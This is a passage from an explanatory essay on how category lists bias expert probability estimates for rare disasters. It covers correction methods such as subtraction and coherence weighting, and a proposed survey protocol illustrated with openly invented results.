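
lower = n / (N + s)

upper = (n + s) / (N + s)

Here s is a positive number that sets how cautious the estimate is. Suppose a kind of disaster has never happened in 98 years and s is 2. Its yearly probability is then between 0 and 2/100, or 2%. The upper limit for the probability that at least one of ten such kinds of disaster happens is also 2%, so listing more of them doesn't raise the total.

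In *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance* (1999), Smithson, Bartos and Takemura tested whether people follow this rule by showing them marbles from a bag of unknown colours. In one study, 103 Australian students estimated limits for the share of orange marbles after seeing four marbles, none of them orange. Only 46% gave zero as the lower limit, and only 35% did so for "any new colour". A lower limit slightly above zero does little harm for one colour, but an analyst who adds up such limits for twenty unseen disasters would report a substantial minimum risk with no evidence for it. More encouragingly, in three of the studies it made no difference whether the marbles people had seen were of two colours or many.

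### Averaging and subtracting

If one set of categories raises an answer and another lowers it, averaging the two answers may cancel the error. In the earlier example of a 30% belief with a w of 0.3, the linear formula gave 36% with two categories and 24% with ten, which average to exactly 30%.

This works because the equal shares, 50% and 10%, happen to average 30%. For a rare event, every practical equal share is too high. If the hospital's power failure has a probability of 0.1% and w is 0.1, the answer is 5.09% when the failure is one of two categories and 1.09% when it is one of ten. The average is 3.09%, about 31 times the true probability.

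An analyst could instead use the difference between the answers to work back to the underlying belief. The two answers differ by 4 percentage points and the equal shares by 40, so w is 0.1, and removing the pull gives a belief of 0.1%. But an error of less than half a percentage point in one answer can produce an impossible result. If the first answer were 5.5% instead of 5.09%, the same calculation would give a probability slightly below zero.

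*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* offers a correction based on interior additivity. This property means that adding the same possibility to a description raises the judged probability by the same amount, whatever the description already covers, as long as it covers something beforehand and still leaves something out afterwards. The linear formula has this property when the number of categories stays the same, because the equal share cancels when we subtract one answer from another.

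Suppose an engineer with a w of 0.2 is forecasting a river's highest level this year and answers only yes-or-no questions. Each answer is then 10% plus 0.8 times the probability the evidence supports. That probability is 50% for "below 1 metre" and 1% for "above 3 metres", so the engineer answers 50% and 10.8%. For "below 1 metre or above 3 metres" it is 51%, so the engineer answers 50.8%. Subtracting the 50% answer for "below 1 metre" leaves 0.8% for "above 3 metres". Adding "above 3 metres" to "1 to 2 metres" also raises the answer by 0.8 points, from 34% to 34.8%.

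| Highest level | Evidence alone | Direct answer | By subtraction | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 metre | 50% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 1 to 2 metres | 30% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 30% |
| 2 to 3 metres | 19% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 19% |
| Above 3 metres | 1% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 120.0% | 80.0% | 100% |

Subtraction removes the fixed 10%, and rescaling removes the factor of 0.8. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* reports that the method reduced partition dependence, but calls this evidence preliminary. The estimate for the rare flood also depends on a difference of less than one percentage point between two large answers. If the engineer rounded to the nearest 5%, that difference would disappear. For a flood with a probability of 0.1%, the difference would be 0.08 percentage points.

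A later correction, from 2016, is for surveys in which experts answer many questions without an interviewer. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* treats each answer as a weighted average of the expert's own belief and three sources of bias, one from the partition and two from answers to previous questions. An analyst can fit this model to data to estimate each bias and then remove it.

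Answers to earlier questions could strongly affect estimates of rare events. Suppose an expert has just given a recession a 40% chance and is now asked about a disaster they believe has a 0.1% chance. If their answer puts 90% of the weight on that belief, 5% on an equal share of 50% and 5% on the previous answer, it will be 0.09% + 2.5% + 2%, or about 4.6%, almost half of which comes from the recession estimate.

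All such corrections depend on using the right formula. If a person with a w of 0.1 answers 5% to a yes-or-no question, the linear formula corrects the answer to zero, while the log-odds formula corrects it to 3.7%. Suleymanov also designed his model to separate people's beliefs from their biased reports, but λ varied so much in the coin-toss experiment that an analyst would have to estimate it separately for each set of categories.

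### Making the answers add up

Analysts can also adjust incoherent answers without a theory of what caused the error. Mandel and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, for a total of 120%. Subtracting five points from each answer gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This is the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%, as measured by the sum of the squared changes.

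Adjusting the intelligence analysts' answers this way reduced their average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Mandel and colleagues measured these errors against a probability calculated from the facts about the tribes.

However, the same adjustment reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21, a similar proportion. The improvement in the analysts' answers therefore didn't require any knowledge of the tribes. Four random numbers between 0% and 100% add up to about 200% on average, so almost any method of bringing the total down to 100% will reduce the error, but it won't show which tribe should have been given a higher probability.

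The adjustment never increases the total squared error, because it moves the answers to the nearest coherent set, and the actual result (100% for one outcome and 0% for the others) is itself a coherent set. But the error on a single outcome can grow, especially if that outcome is rare. Suppose a person gives a disaster 1% and two ordinary outcomes 60% and 70%. The nearest coherent set is 0%, 45% and 55%, which makes the disaster impossible. If the ordinary outcomes instead get 40% and 50%, the adjustment adds three points to each answer and the disaster rises to 4%. Dividing each answer by the total would give the disaster 0.8% in the first case and 1.1% in the second, which is more sensible but doesn't make the original 1% accurate.

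The same method can reconcile a list with a direct estimate. If a person gives a disaster a 1% chance and also gives 1% to each of the nine routes that make it up, the nearest coherent answers are 1.8% for the disaster and 0.2% for each route. With 99 routes at 1% each, the disaster gets 1.98%. The result stays close to the direct estimate because small changes to many routes close most of the gap. The calculation does not test whether the direct estimate deserves that much weight.

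A further step is to give more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* developed this approach for forecasters, and one common formula is:

weight = e^(−β × d)

Here d is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set, and β sets how severe the penalty is. With a β of 5, someone who answers 50% for all four tribes gets 8% of the weight given to a perfectly coherent person.

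The results of weighting vary with the task. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* found that weighting improved forecasts from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election. Collins, Mandel and colleagues found in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that, compared with equal weights, weighting reduced error by up to 21% on general knowledge and up to 38% on problems that supplied statistics. But weighting did slightly worse than equal weights for the intelligence analysts.

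Coherence can sometimes identify experts on general-knowledge questions. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give him 100%, Buzz Aldrin 0% and "Armstrong or Aldrin" 100%, even if the questions are far apart. People who are guessing will find it harder to stay consistent. This is why Collins and colleagues found that weighting answers by coherence worked better when dozens of other questions separated the related ones.

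In the statistical problems, however, four participants answered 50% to everything. Because these answers were perfectly coherent, the strongest weighting gave them a large influence on the result, even though they were badly wrong. Like the betting measure for language models, the score also barely penalizes incoherent estimates of rare events. A person who gives 0.1% both to a disaster and to each of its ten routes keeps about 99% of full weight when β is 5.

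### A protocol for a rare catastrophe

An analyst can use the following procedure to combine some of these remedies and measure how much distortion remains. Researchers have tested several parts of it, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal.

Suppose an institute wants the probability that a disaster will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. It randomly divides 400 specialists into four groups. The first group gives a single estimate without seeing a list of causes. The second sees a list of eight causes but also gives a single estimate. The third gives separate estimates for three broad causes and "any other cause". The fourth does the same for the eight narrower causes, which together make up the three broad ones. The third and fourth groups then estimate the total directly. To avoid counting a disaster twice, the institute assigns each one to the cause that would kill the most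 people.

The institute adds up each specialist's estimates for the separate causes before taking the median across specialists, because the sum of the medians for each cause generally differs from the median of the specialists' totals. The results below are invented.

| What the specialists saw | Median sum of separate answers | Median direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heading only | – | 0.2% |
| List of eight causes, one answer | – | 0.3% |
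| Three broad causes and "any other" | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Eight narrower causes and "any other" | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The list alone raised the estimate from 0.2% to 0.3%, which may usefully correct for forgotten dangers. When each of the same eight causes had its own question, the total was 1.8%. That total averages 0.2% for each of nine questions, and the 0.8% averages 0.2% for each of four. This pattern suggests that the specialists gave about the same small number for every question, and that the total mostly reflects how many questions the institute asked.

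Researchers have often used random assignment to show that a breakdown changes answers, and Hill's experiment shows why a direct estimate is worth collecting as well. Specialists may still assign too little probability to "any other cause", and nobody knows whether asking them for two or three examples of other causes would correct this in estimates of catastrophes. The institute should also let specialists skip causes they know nothing about. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* addresses how to combine such incomplete answers.

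The scale needs more testing than any other part. It should allow answers from one in a million up to near certainty, without implying that answers normally fall at either end. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages below 1%, and warns against changing the denominator, since some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. The institute could therefore ask for a number "out of 1,000,000" every time.

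*The Improbability Scale* proposes a different format, in which each extra point means an event is ten times less likely. A probability of 1% scores 2, and one in a million scores 6. Being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4. The scale is meant for explaining risks to the public, so it would need testing before anyone used it to collect estimates.

Familiar risks such as lightning can help people find their place on a scale. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* examined lists of comparison risks in three studies of unlikely hazards. But the public's estimates of extinction were far lower when the question included low-probability examples, so the institute should show such examples to a random half of each group and publish both sets of answers. It should also ask about some rare events with known frequencies, to check whether specialists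 overestimate everything at the low end of the new scale. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, similarly used known probabilities to compare five response formats.

Surveying more specialists would not solve that problem. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities can carry over into the average of their answers. A survey of 4,000 specialists might produce a very precise average that is still distorted.

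The institute should report the spread between formats separately from the disagreement between specialists. In the invented results, the estimates range from 0.2% to 1.8%, a ninefold difference. If a government would pay for the same precautions at either estimate, it doesn't need to settle which format is right. If it would pay only at 1.8%, the decision depends on how the institute divided the question, and the government should ask for evidence about the individual causes before it spends the money.
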